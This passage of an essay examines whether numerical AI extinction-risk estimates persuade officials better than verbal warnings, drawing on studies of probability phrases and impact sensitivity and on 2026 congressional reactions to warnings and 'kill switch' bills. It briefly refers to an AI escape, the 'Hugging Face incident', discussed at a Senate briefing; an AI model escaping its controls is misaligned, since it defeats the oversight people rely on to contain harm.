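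The first finding is harder to apply to AI because its effect depends on which action an official considers risky. An official who sees building superintelligence as the gamble should become more cautious about it on reading "10%" instead of "a serious chance". But for a legislator who sees banning a valuable technology as the gamble, a number might strengthen the case for a commission or another year of study, which is not what most campaigners want. Friedman and colleagues also compared numbers with words, not large numbers with small ones, so their experiments can't show whether officials would treat 1% and 10% differently.

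### What "very unlikely" covers

Readers disagree widely about probability words. In research cited by Mellers and colleagues, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Interpretations also depend on the event, and most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted is higher than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. If the same holds for extinction, a warning in words will make it sound more probable than the writer intended, because the outcome is so bad.

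American intelligence agencies have an official scale of seven phrases for probability, each tied to a numerical range. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5% to 20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people, about half of them Australians, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. People who saw only the words agreed with the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 66% when each phrase had its range in brackets after it. Linking to a table of the ranges, or showing a pop-up when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase, made little difference. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened such a table only one time in eight.

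These were members of the public, though Wintle and colleagues point out that policymakers read such reports too. Choosing better ranges can also help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from the meanings people already attach to probability phrases. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

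On the official scale, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is "very unlikely". An analyst who followed the rules would have to describe it that way to a minister, who might well find it reassuring. The same phrase covers everything from 5% to 20%. Anything below 5% is "almost no chance", so a 1% risk gets the same label as Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, which is a million times lower.

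Numbers carry more information than words, at least when people who forecast often use them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 764,448 numerical forecasts of world events by 1,718 people and rounded them, as an agency does when it replaces a percentage with a phrase, which made the forecasts less accurate. But those questions, such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, were resolved soon enough to score the forecasts, whereas nobody can check whether the difference between a 10% and a 12% p(doom) means anything.

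In 2011 the CIA first told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for something more definite, the answers reportedly ranged from 35% to 95%, a spread almost as wide as the one for AI risk. He wondered whether such figures "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". Yet he learned something by asking why they differed. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, had said 60%, and explained that the agency's mistake about weapons in Iraq had left him wary of circumstantial evidence.

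A senator who hears one AI scientist put the risk at 99.99% and another put it near zero can ask why they disagree. If Field's survey is right, it is because they expect different kinds of AI. That explanation is more useful to a legislator than any average of the two figures.

### Ten times the impact, twice the value

The public responds weakly to scale, but one might expect officials who handle budgets to respond more. Toma and Bell (2022) compared the two groups in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. In 2021 they surveyed 192 federal employees from 22 American agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, and later ran a similar experiment on the public. Both groups said how much they valued government programmes whose impact varied.

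Toma and Bell report the results as an elasticity, the percentage by which someone's valuation of a programme rises when its impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means that twice the impact gets twice the value. They also tried two aids: showing two programmes side by side instead of one alone, and converting a programme's total cost into an annual cost per person affected. The table adds what each elasticity implies for a programme with ten times the impact, assuming the elasticity stays the same over that range.

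| Group | Elasticity without an aid | Value placed on ten times the impact | Elasticity with an aid | Value placed on ten times the impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal employees | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Public | 0.21 | 1.6 times as much | 0.42 | 2.6 times as much |

Officials were more sensitive to impact than the public, but their valuations were nowhere near proportional to it. Members of the public with an aid were more sensitive than officials without one. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that officials' self-reported experience with evaluating programmes made no difference to their sensitivity. Respondents who felt surer of their answers were slightly more sensitive, and the aids made people surer. Toma and Bell's explanation is that people find it hard to combine several unfamiliar quantities into one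 judgment, so their valuations are noisy and bunch together.

If officials judged multipliers as they judged these programmes, they would treat "a million times too dangerous" as about six times as serious as "4,000 times", although the number is 250 times as large. The public would treat it as about three times as serious. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply the elasticity far beyond the range of an ordinary budget decision, and to dangers instead of programme benefits. They do suggest that a campaigner gains little by saving the largest multiplier for officials.

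The aids look easier to apply to AI. Among the public, the side-by-side display raised the elasticity by 0.25 and the cost conversion raised it by 0.17. The side-by-side version would be a briefing paper that lists AI next to a pandemic, a reactor accident and a plane crash in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year. A multiplier gives one of these comparisons without showing either quantity.

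Converting a reduction in risk into a cost per life could cause trouble. In Gowers' example, a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction saves more than eight million expected lives, so a $1 billion research programme that achieved it would cost less than $125 per expected life. A budget official who saw a figure that low would probably, and rightly, question the 0.1% before approving the money.

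### Politicians read evidence as partisans do

The evidence on elected politicians is less flattering than the evidence on budget officials and security analysts. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people outside politics responded to decision problems. The politicians were at least as prone to common decision-making errors. Whether they took a gamble depended strongly on how the researchers framed its outcomes. They were also more inclined than other people to stick with a failing course because of what they had already spent on it, and to favour whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo.

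That last result bears on AI because letting companies carry on is the status quo almost everywhere. A proposal to stop them therefore has to overcome a preference for the status quo that has nothing to do with the size of the risk. A multiplier might help by framing the current course as a departure from the safety rules that already apply to aircraft and reactors, but nobody has tested this.

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues asked Danish local politicians to interpret information that either suited or contradicted their existing attitudes. The politicians misread it in the direction of those attitudes. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but the bias grew. They did not find backfire, in which evidence pushes beliefs in the opposite direction. The result does suggest that adding a fourth expert estimate to three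 won't win over a legislator who dislikes regulation, and might make it easier for them to discount all of the estimates.

The closest thing to a test on AI is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy, with a story in some emails and expert information in others. Although the subject is technical, stories engaged legislators at least as well as expert information did. The study measured engagement, such as following a link to further material, but not belief or votes. Expert information also isn't the same thing as a probability, and the study predates the public argument over extinction odds by several years.

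### What legislators made of the warnings

In April 2026, Senator Sanders brought Chinese and American scientists together for a public panel on the threat from AI, and Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published the transcript. The panellists were asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. All four said that such warnings were not overstated, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, put the odds higher, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports. Their agreement shows little because Sanders chose the panel. His remark that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate is more informative, since Hinton's figure was already well known and the Center for AI Safety's statement was almost three years old.

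Coxon's resignation post changed the mood in Congress within days. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a growing number of lawmakers calling for regulation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of them, mostly Democrats. Their proposals included a mandatory "kill switch", a special committee on AI and a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four session days left before the November elections.

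The 10% figure may not have caused this reaction, since none of the lawmakers in Solender's account mentions a probability. The line from Coxon's post that set off the alarm doesn't include one either. It said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's 10% figure came afterwards. Members of Congress may have reacted to the number, the deadline, a man giving up his shares in the company, or the 110 million views.

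One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, had the opposite reaction. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is the clearest statement by an official of what the discrepancy experiments predict, but it is one person's account of their own reactions. The same lawmaker favoured a special committee, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn about AI in depth when the committee could do it for them.

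Sanders held his private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident (Stan 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Senators could therefore hear about an actual escape as well as forecasts, and none of the message tests tried that combination. Afterwards Hinton publicly stressed a deadline more than a probability, warning that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits (Fourlis 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). He also proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objected that this could harm innovation.

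On the same day, Paul blocked a "kill switch" bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul objected to the cost of the remedy, and his objection didn't depend on whether extinction has a 1% or a 20% chance. A larger multiplier wouldn't answer it unless he also accepted that the remedy would work.

Other senators wanted to move faster. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had been pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement two days before the briefing, and the briefing didn't produce any. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce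 a joint bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

None of this shows that the figures failed. Congress had only a few working days left and an election coming, and we can't compare it with a Congress that heard the same warnings without the numbers. Sanders kept warning about AI, calling it a national emergency in December. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) puts experts' warning that AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" at the top of its story, without a percentage.

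### What is different about an official

People who brief governments often say that officials need a different message because officials are accountable, have trained staff, work with existing limits on risk and fear seeming alarmist. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Training has the best support. Two minutes of it improved the judgments of security officials, and a simple change of layout made federal employees more sensitive to scale. But officials got this help while making their decisions, and the public benefited from the same layouts. A politician's staff could plausibly catch a misleading multiplier before it reaches the politician, but this is untested, and the anonymous committee Democrat didn't plan to have staff study the subject.

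Nuclear and aviation regulation use risk thresholds, so an inspector who learns that a plant exceeds its limit tenfold has a procedure to follow. An MP who learns that AI is ten times too risky has no such procedure, because no law sets the limit. This is a good reason to expect a multiplier to move a regulator more than a legislator, especially if it is a multiple of the regulator's own limit, but no experiment has compared the two groups.

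The idea that accountability makes officials harder to sway by framing has weaker support than its reputation suggests. Politicians answer to voters, but in Sheffer and colleagues' experiments framing swayed them as easily as it swayed people who answer to nobody. Accountability may instead affect what officials are willing to put in writing. Critics of the intelligence agencies allege that analysts choose vague words so that nobody can prove them wrong, and a minister could have the same reason to avoid repeating "10%" in parliament. A written number can later be used against an official who ignored it or one who spent money on a disaster that never came.

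The only evidence that officials fear seeming alarmist is testimony, and the testimony from September is ambiguous. The committee Democrat thought that extreme predictions damage people's credibility, but would say so only anonymously. This member of Congress seems to have seen some danger in looking too calm, at least that week.
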